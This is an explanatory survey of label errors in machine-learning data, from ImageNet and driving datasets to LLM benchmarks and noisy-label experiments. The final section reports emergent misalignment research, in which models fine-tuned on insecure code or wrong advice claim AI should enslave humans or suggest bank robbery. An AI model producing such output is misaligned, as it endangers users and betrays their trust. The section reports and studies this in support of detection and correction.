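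Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find the label errors exactly even when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they fall on the right side of their thresholds. The proof assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, leopards may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every image of a leopard must have the same chance of being labeled "jaguar".

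The scooter riders in the previous section violate this assumption. If annotators mark all of them as pedestrians, a classifier trained on three quarters of the data predicts "pedestrian" with high probability for the scooter riders in the last quarter, and confident learning flags none of them. The method finds labels that conflict with the general pattern of a dataset, so it is weakest on the systematic errors that do the most damage.

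Confident learning flags correct labels on unusual examples, such as a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors found by confident learning did not match those that people recognised. People therefore need to check the flagged examples before deleting them.

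### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the recorded label, the suggested alternative, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label.

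The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples on average, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or almost 6%, in ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs and is commonly used as a test set. They agreed on a single replacement label for only about half of these errors.

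The true rates are higher because the crowdworkers saw only flagged examples. Experts therefore reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, both flagged and unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each label instead of the crowdworkers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which brings the estimate for the whole set close to 20%. More than half of the problem images showed objects from two classes, so no single label could be complete. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better label.

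Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it reversed their ranking on the images for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a replacement label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

To find out when this reversal would affect the overall ranking, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test set to increase the share of mislabelled ones. On corrected labels, the larger ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 at the actual share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 wins once the share reaches about 9%. Larger networks still tend to score better on the original labels, so an engineer who has only those labels may choose the worse network.

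This fits the earlier calculation, in which the system that copies the annotators' mistakes scores higher. But part of the reversal may come from the method. A ResNet-50's predictions flagged the images and suggested the replacement labels. This probably favours similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself came second on the corrected labels. The same trend appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10. The paper leaves open whether large networks learn the errors from their training labels or whether researchers have, over the years, favoured designs that do well on the faulty test.

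### Answer keys for language models

Language models are usually scored on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with an answer key. As models improve, faulty items account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model correctly answers 98% of the sound questions, then about 72% of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong labels or bad questions caused more than half of model errors on most of the benchmarks it examined, with a high of 93%. Almost every model still made some genuine mistakes on the researchers' cleaned versions of the benchmarks.

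For programming tasks, the answer key is a set of automated tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, most often tests that required a detail missing from the task description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% applies only to this harder subset, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

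OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions.

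Datasets written by experts can contain such errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

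*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor on 1,047 questions that ask for a clinical score based on a patient's notes. For 26.6% of the questions, at least four copies flagged the recorded answer. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage. This is encouraging, but seven cases are far too few to confirm the rate.

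Errors also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined Icelandic tests and judged only 20% of the items in one machine-translated science test acceptable. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traces some wrong labels to source datasets that developers had copied without correcting them. Land uses a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. The method flags a question if strong language models tend to get it "wrong" while weak ones get it "right". Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

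### Missing boxes in driving data

In driving datasets, the most common error is an object with no box. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched for such objects in a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which had paid a leading commercial vendor for the labels. Their software, Fixy, runs a trained detector on the laser scans and links its boxes from frame to frame. It excludes objects that a person also boxed and ranks the rest by how typical their size and speed are. A box with the volume of a truck and a steady speed is probably a truck that the annotators missed, while one that keeps changing size is more likely to be the detector's mistake.

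The search found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes. The missing objects included moving cars within 20 metres of the recording vehicle. About 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for hand-written rules. The researchers also checked one 15-second scene from their own organisation exhaustively and found 24 objects without labels, 18 of which Fixy had ranked near the top. That scene had already failed an audit, so it probably has more missing labels than most. In the same organisation's data, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the annotators and the internal auditors had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

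Fixy can only find objects that its detector recognises. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* by having people re-annotate four datasets. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds, each starting from the points already there. Others then drew a box around each point, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. The number of boxes rose by 60% for KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, and by 5% for Cityscapes, another set of street scenes.

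The 60% says more about KITTI's labelling rules than about careless annotators. KITTI has "don't care" regions, in which the original annotators did not box individual objects, and the new count includes the objects there. Penquitt and colleagues also give a stricter count, which covers only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class is at least 80% certain according to the annotators' votes. These are the results as a percentage of the original boxes:

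| Dataset | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, strict count | Badly placed boxes, strict count | Wrong class, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

By the strict count, KITTI has fewer missing boxes than Cityscapes, but that count leaves out a lot, including cars less than 40 pixels high. With KITTI's camera, a car 1.5 metres tall falls below that height beyond about 27 metres, a distance that a vehicle at 50 km/h covers in two seconds. A planner has to account for cars further away than that. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) relabelled 97 KITTI images and raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Almost all the additions were cars, mostly distant or partly hidden ones.

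The new labels are also incomplete. Experts who checked a sample of KITTI images found that 11.6% of visible objects still had no box, down from 41.5%. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) got better results on a narrower task. It rechecked only KITTI's pedestrians, and an expert review of 200 corrected images then found two people who had arguably been missed.

Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of six detectors as largely stable under the new labels, which is fair for their two collections of everyday photographs but less so for KITTI. On KITTI, the detector that had ranked first fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision, a standard score out of 100. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The detectors tuned on KITTI had probably learned to ignore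 distant cars, as its annotators had.

Software for finding label errors also does worse on real errors than on artificial ones. On the Cityscapes errors, none of the three published methods that Penquitt and colleagues tested beat a simple baseline, which takes the detector's boxes that match no label and ranks them by confidence. At its best setting, the baseline found 44% of the errors, and 28% of the boxes it flagged were actual errors.

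Counting label errors doesn't show how much they change what a network learns. Kang and colleagues report that their internal detector, trained on audited labels, did better than one trained on the Lyft data, and they attribute this mainly to label quality. But the two datasets also came from different sensors and used different classes. Isolating the effect of the labels requires training the same network on the original and corrected versions of one dataset.

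### Ordinary traffic and unknown traffic lights

Even if every missing box were drawn, the dataset would still lack situations that were never recorded. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) report that the car is driving straight in about 74% of nuScenes, a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. The search of Waymo's logs described earlier kept only about 0.03% of the miles as unusual or difficult.

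Companies can choose to publish the more interesting parts of their recordings. Ettinger and colleagues selected scenes with interactions between road users for the 574-hour Waymo Open Motion Dataset. About 68% of its nine-second scenes include an intersection with traffic lights. When the makers of a public dataset select scenes this way, the share of interactive scenes doesn't show how common they are on the road.

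In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that 71.7% of the traffic-light states in the dataset are missing or unknown, mainly because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face it. A network trained on these scenes therefore gets examples of cross traffic stopping and starting without the signal that explains it.

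Some of the recorded traffic light states are also wrong. Yan and colleagues point to queues of cars that set off while the dataset shows a red light. Their software infers each light's state from how cars approach it and from the standard rules for which movements can have a green light together. It filled in all the missing states, and the share of vehicles that appear to run a red light fell from 15.7% to 2.9%.

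The original 15.7% is implausibly high, so many of the recorded states must have been wrong. The fall to 2.9% is weaker evidence that the new states are right, because the software chooses states that fit the traffic. If a driver really ran a red light, the software may change the recorded state to green. Checking the new states properly would require an independent record, such as the signal controller's log.

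### Robotaxis filmed from a helicopter

*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares the Waymo dataset with separately collected data, whereas Yan and colleagues had to check the dataset against itself. In late January 2023, a helicopter flying at 500 feet followed driverless robotaxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler, Arizona, and filmed them with a high-resolution camera. Software then extracted the path of every vehicle from the video. To measure the software's errors, the researchers noted by hand when vehicles passed 40 landmarks on a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with the software's. The standard deviation of the errors was about 1.1 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it.

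The researchers first compared headways at green lights, meaning the time between one car in the queue crossing the line and the next. In Phoenix, they measured these directly from the video. Robotaxis behind a human driver there had headways of about 2 seconds, shorter than any of the 169 such headways in the Waymo dataset, although the Phoenix sample had only seven. The headways of human drivers behind other human drivers did not differ detectably between the two sources. But they were longer in the Waymo dataset than in a 2005 study of three American intersections, at 2.89 seconds versus 2.31 for the second car in the queue.

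The second comparison looked at cars braking to a stop behind another car, with 38 cases from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo. Zhang and colleagues described each moment by the gap, the car's speed and the difference in speed from the car ahead. They stretched or compressed time to line up each pair of stops, then calculated a distance that measured how different the two were. Noise in the helicopter data could make the Phoenix stops look different even if the driving were identical. To correct for this, the researchers added known amounts of noise, observed how the distances changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

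After this correction, the Phoenix stops still differed more from the Waymo stops than the Waymo stops did from one another. The researchers randomly reassigned the distances to the two groups 5,000 times, and the difference was never as large as the real one. The third comparison, of 13 lane changes by robotaxis in Phoenix with 200 from the Waymo dataset, gave a similar result (p = 0.0086). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo dataset underrepresents short headways and abrupt braking.

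The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The shuffling test treats 29,450 distances between Phoenix and Waymo stops as separate observations, although they all involve the same 38 Phoenix stops. One unusual Phoenix stop therefore affects 775 distances, and the p-value is too small. The lane-change test has the same problem, with only 13 Phoenix cases. The robotaxi headways are simpler evidence because the researchers read them frame by frame, but there are only seven.

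Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smoothing in offboard labelling explains part of the difference. If a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, averaging over one second makes it look like gentle braking at 2.4 m/s². Smoothing explains the headways less well, because blurring the tracks of two cars should not add most of a second to the time between them.

Zhang and colleagues list other possible causes. The Waymo recordings date from before 2021, and Waymo, which runs the Phoenix robotaxis, has updated its software substantially since. The Waymo data come from six cities, while the helicopter covered a small area in sunny weather. The Waymo data were also recorded by lasers and cameras on the car, and the helicopter data by a camera overhead. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it gives modellers a reason to check the Waymo dataset against recent local traffic before they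 rely on it for how closely cars follow or how hard they brake. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model, so the comparison does not measure what a network would learn from the smoother tracks.

### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

An audit that looks only for wrong entries will miss a proxy label that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. The best-known case is described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients.

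Cost differs from need because less is spent on people who have trouble getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital, including their diagnoses and test results. At the same level of health, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

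The cost records were correct, so neither confident learning nor rechecking the bills would have found the problem. More data would have made the algorithm better at predicting cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate measure of health. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

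The recorded actions that planners learn from are proxies too, in this case for driving quality. A steering angle can be recorded correctly to a fraction of a degree and still come from a driver who was following too closely. The expert ratings that Xu and colleagues collected measure driving quality separately, as do crashes and near misses.

### What practitioners report

Interviews can reveal what a finished dataset can't, such as why nobody collected a certain kind of example. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for high-stakes uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States. The interviews covered data cascades, which are data problems that cause further harm downstream, often long after the original mistake. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced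 at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in the same project.

The causes included field conditions that differed from the training data, too little knowledge of the subject, and poor documentation when data passed between organisations. The interviewees also said that work on models brought more recognition than work on data. These are recollections from people who agreed to talk about data problems, so the 92% doesn't show what share of AI projects fail for this reason. The interviews are more useful for explaining how the problems arise and why teams notice them late.

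In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five tools had high accuracy on labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. When the managers asked where the labels came from, they realised that the labels recorded only the experts' conclusions, which were often uncertain, and left out how doctors deal with that uncertainty in practice. A high score meant that a tool agreed with the labels, but the managers had taken it to mean that the tool would be useful to a doctor.

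In vehicle perception, the difficulties start before annotation begins. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed practitioners in the Swedish car industry, where carmakers often buy data and annotations from other companies. The interviewees found it hard to specify what they needed, partly because they lacked good measures of data quality and a clear definition of a good annotation. Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed people at several European companies and research institutes. The recurring errors they list include ambiguous instructions and missing rare cases as well as badly drawn bounding boxes.

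Kang and colleagues describe the same arrangement from the buyer's side. Outside vendors label short scenes and in-house expert auditors check them, but checking every scene would cost too much. Auditors who follow the same instructions as the annotators will also miss any errors that the instructions cause.

### When annotators disagree

The number of errors in a dataset also depends on who decides what an error is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Of 450 suspicious pairs, one AI judge confirmed that 191 had wrong labels. At least two of three judges agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

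Some researchers conclude that datasets should preserve disagreement. Penquitt and colleagues store the share of votes for each class, called a soft label, instead of only the winner. Suppose 4 of 11 annotators think a dark shape at the roadside is a person and 7 think it is a post. Storing only the majority label, "post", would remove their disagreement from the data. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for no reason, a car should brake once the probability of a person exceeds about 1%, so its planner needs to know that the probability is near 36%. Penquitt and colleagues found no correlation between a detector's average precision and how closely its probabilities matched the annotators' votes. A team that looks only at average precision would therefore not find out whether its detector is uncertain about the same objects as the annotators.

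The case against soft labels is that many questions have one right answer even when annotators disagree. The shape was either a person or a post, and a later frame or a laser scan may show which. If so, four votes out of 11 measure how hard the image was to read. Votes also depend on how the researchers ask. When Penquitt and colleagues suggested a class to annotators, its share of the votes was 17 percentage points higher than without a suggestion for kitchen objects, but almost the same for KITTI. Careless work and vague instructions also cause disagreement, which a soft label does not distinguish from real ambiguity.

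The better kind of label depends on whether more evidence could settle the question. More evidence could identify the shape at the roadside, so engineers should look for it and score the detector against the answer. No later frame will settle whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the split vote is the most accurate record available unless the safety requirements define the class. Storing the individual votes keeps both options open, because engineers can reduce 11 votes to one label later but can't recover the votes from the label.

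## Experiments with wrong labels

Unlike audits, experiments can isolate the effect of label errors, because researchers can train the same network on the same inputs and change only the labels. Most use small images and randomly inserted errors. This makes the results easy to interpret, but random errors differ from many that annotators make.

### Networks can fit meaningless labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label, but it was right on only 9.8% of new photographs, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again fitted all the training data and was right on 86% of new photographs. On ImageNet, with over a million training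 photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

These results undermined a common explanation, that networks work on new inputs because they can fit only fairly simple patterns, so any pattern they do fit is probably real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that a learner that limited should have had a high training error on random labels, but these networks had almost none. Weight decay, a standard precaution that penalises large weights, stopped only one of the network types from fitting the random labels. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

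Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set whatever the share of random labels, and their error on new photographs rose steadily as that share increased. They were still learning the real pattern while memorising the wrong labels.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which this happens by corrupting between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracking accuracy during training. Accuracy on correctly labelled new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the wrong ones. This makes sense because an adjustment that helps with one picture of a frog usually helps with thousands of others, while one that fits a single wrong label helps only with that label.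 Researchers can derive the order mathematically for simplified networks without nonlinear steps. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), such networks learn the strongest regularities first and memorise noise late.

Engineers can therefore stop training near the peak. They can also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Of the methods that Arpit and colleagues compared, dropout was the best at hindering the memorisation of random labels without hurting performance on real ones. Both methods probably make the network perform worse in rare situations, because they also make it harder to memorise correct labels on one-off examples such as the person on stilts.

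### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Replacing correct labels with random ones adds errors and removes good examples at the same time. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these effects by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, a network still recognised 91% of new digits. Because a random label is right one time in ten, the true label was only slightly more common than any wrong one, appearing on average in 11 of every 101 cases while each wrong label appeared in 10. Networks also reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one, and 70% on ImageNet with five, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

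With this many wrong labels, the network needs a much larger training set. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 examples in total. This increase is close to what the flip-rate calculation suggests. If the useful signal shrinks to 1/(1 + α) of its size, the total number of examples should grow in proportion to (1 + α)², which is a factor of about 21 between these two cases, compared with the measured factor of 23.

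Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that this tolerance reaches the theoretical limit. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, suitable networks approach the best achievable accuracy as the data grow, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 50% for two classes, as before, and 90% for ten. In the MNIST experiment, which had ten classes, about 89% of the labels were wrong.

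Rolnick and colleagues also tested unevenly spread errors, using 20 noisy labels per correct one and making one wrong digit more frequent than the others. Accuracy barely changed until that wrong label was almost as common as the right one. In all of these tests, however, the chance of each wrong label depended at most on the true class and never on the image. Every 7 was equally likely to be labelled "1", whether it was neat or barely legible, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on digits that are hard to read.

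### Inside networks trained on random errors

Accuracy describes only a network's answers. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, examined what random errors do to the layers in between. They used a measure called the information imbalance, which asks whether examples that are close together in one representation are also close together in another. For N examples and representations A and B,

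Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of each example's nearest neighbour in A),

where the closest example has rank 0, the next closest has rank 1, and so on. If Δ(A → B) is near 0, neighbours in A are also neighbours in B. If A says nothing about B, it is near 1 for large N.

For example, let A be the positions of Madrid, Lisbon, New York and Boston on a map, and let B be their latitudes alone. On the map, Madrid and Lisbon are nearest neighbours, and so are New York and Boston. By latitude, the closest city to Madrid is New York, so Lisbon has rank 1 for Madrid. Boston likewise has rank 1 for New York, behind Madrid, and the other two ranks are 0. The average rank is 0.5, so Δ(A → B) = (2/4) × 0.5 = 0.25. In the other direction, New York is Madrid's nearest neighbour by latitude but the furthest from it on the map, which gives it rank 2. The four ranks are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so Δ(B → A) =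 0.5, which is chance level for only four cities. Map position therefore predicts latitude better than the reverse. Researchers can use this asymmetry to say, without any labels, that one representation contains more information than another.

Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and networks with four convolutional stages on all of CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the share of labels they randomised, then compared the networks' activity on 2,000 test images. Test labels were always correct.

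As the networks got wider, their test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which they could only just fit every training label, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak was higher when more of the labels were wrong. At the peak, a network has few ways to fit the labels, so fitting the wrong ones distorts its other answers. A much wider network has many ways to fit the same labels and tends to end up with one that distorts its other answers less.

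The researchers calculated the imbalance between the last hidden layers of pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. This imbalance fell, rose and fell again at roughly the same widths as the test error. In the widest networks it fell to nearly zero whatever the share of random labels, so the two networks in each pair arranged the test images in nearly the same way.

A network trained on correct labels and one trained on partly random labels also became more alike as they got wider. At moderate error rates, their hidden layers became almost equally informative. In narrow networks, a few wrong labels made the hidden layer slightly more informative, possibly because errors keep a small network from settling on a poor solution too early.

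The layer just before the output, which holds one score per class, did not recover in this way. Its imbalance between two wide networks stayed well above zero and rose with the share of random labels, even though both networks had trained on the same wrong labels. The last hidden layer also predicted these scores less well than in networks trained on correct labels. So the wide networks still arranged images sensibly, and most of the damage was in the step that turns this arrangement into an answer. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes work that also found memorisation confined to the last few layers, with earlier layers largely unaffected by wrong labels.

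The hidden layers may have stayed stable under wrong labels because even correct labels changed them little. A very wide layer with random, untrained weights already separates images well enough for a final layer to classify them. Researchers call the activity of such a layer random features. On MNIST, Umar and colleagues found that the hidden layers of very wide networks trained on correct labels became nearly equivalent to random features. Wrong labels might do more harm to a network that has to learn complicated features from its labels, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

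Training on fully random labels left a network's hidden layer less useful than no training at all. The team trained wide networks on random MNIST labels, kept the hidden layer and fitted a new classifier on top of it with the correct labels. This classifier was consistently less accurate than one built on the random features of an untrained layer. The gap was smaller for networks with more weights per training example.

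In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared the mislabelled and correctly labelled images in a fixed set of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They treated the network's activity in the last hidden layer for each image as a point and joined all points closer together than some distance, which they gradually increased. As the distance grows, loops of joined points appear and later fill in. The researchers added up the ranges of distance over which the loops lasted. After ten passes through the training data, the totals were similar for correctly and wrongly labelled images. After 50 passes, the total for mislabelled images was 29% or 37% higher, depending on the error rate, and it was higher in every run.

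At that point the network gave the wrong recorded label for only 7–11% of the mislabelled images, and the correct label for 71–79%. The errors had therefore changed the representation of these images before they changed most of the answers. This is compatible with the stable hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because those measurements used test images, which never had a wrong label. Loops may not be the right thing to measure, however. The extra difference between the groups disappeared when the team allowed for how widely each class was spread, and a much simpler quantity, the average size of the activity, estimated the error rate slightly better.

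### Errors that depend on the content

Sun and colleagues also planned a test in which ambiguous images would be the most likely to get a wrong label. But their software shuffled the images before scoring them for ambiguity and then assigned the scores in the wrong order, so it effectively relabelled images at random. They report it as a test of random errors. Content-dependent errors are much harder to set up than random ones, as this mistake shows, which is one reason random errors dominate the literature.

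In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei and colleagues (2021) had people relabel CIFAR-10 and found that the labelers' mistakes depended on the individual image as well as its class. Methods for learning from faulty labels had more trouble with these human mistakes than with the artificial errors usually used to test them.

Networks are therefore robust to label noise only if the right label is the most common one for each recognisable kind of example, and if there are enough examples for the network to pick it out. The MNIST training data met both conditions with 89% of its labels wrong, but the dataset with mislabelled scooter riders does not, even though only 2% of its labels are wrong.

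Such errors also arise when experts label medical images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade its severity from photographs of the back of the eye. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018) compared two kinds of ground truth. One was the majority vote of ophthalmologists who had graded each photograph independently. The other was adjudication, in which three retinal specialists discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade.

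The majority vote missed about 16% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in the adjudicated grades. The most common reason for a difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Voting corrects mistakes that graders make independently, but it helps much less when a sign is so faint that most graders overlook it.

Adjudicating all of the more than 1.6 million training images would have been far too expensive. The team left most of the labels as they were and used a few thousand adjudicated images to choose between versions of the system. The system's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one, rose from 0.934 to 0.986. However, the new system also used higher-resolution photographs, in which microaneurysms are easier to see, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone. The result suggests that a small set of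 carefully checked labels is worth having even when the training set can't be fixed, because without it the team would have chosen the version that best reproduced the graders' oversights.

### How far the small image tests carry over

The ImageNet results show that some of the tolerance for random errors persists at larger scale. The findings about hidden layers have been tested less widely. Umar and colleagues used two simple types of network on small images, and they name ImageNet and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as what to test next. Sun and colleagues tested more systems and got mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the loop measure for networks trained on wrong labels started below that of networks trained on correct labels and later overtook it. It never overtook it on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

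The tests also use many examples of each class, while driving data contain few examples of rare situations. At α = 10, the MNIST network needed about 200 correct labels for each digit. If a fleet has recorded six horse-drawn carts and annotators mislabelled four of them, the correct label has no clear lead over the wrong ones.

Driving systems have to learn positions as well as classes. The random-label experiments used only class labels, so they did not test errors in positions.

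The networks in these experiments also started from random weights, so the labels were their only source of information about what was in an image. Many large systems start from a network that has already learned a lot from other data. Training such a network on wrong labels can change its behaviour in areas the new data don't cover.

### Wrong answers in language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller set of requests paired with the answers they want, which serve as labels. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it generated claims that AI should enslave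 humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The original experiments had two controls. Training on the same requests with secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect, at least on the standard test questions, when the request gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as teaching a class on security. The answers in this second control were as insecure as before, but they were now a suitable response to the request.

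Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in many other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and asked it 44 unrelated questions. Every set of incorrect answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

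To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased after fine-tuning. They then added each of the top 1,000 separately to the original model's activity while it was answering, a technique called steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned.

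Ten features had a strong effect. In ordinary text, the strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. These interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a probe would be.

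Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Characters who give bad advice in one area tend to behave badly in others, and strengthening one of them is an easy way to make incorrect answers more probable. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

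Wang and colleagues also varied the share of incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild even then. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5%, when the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Monitoring the feature could therefore give an earlier warning than questioning the model, but only when researchers have already identified the feature linked to the problem.

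The change was easy to reverse on the same test. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviour remained slightly above its original level.

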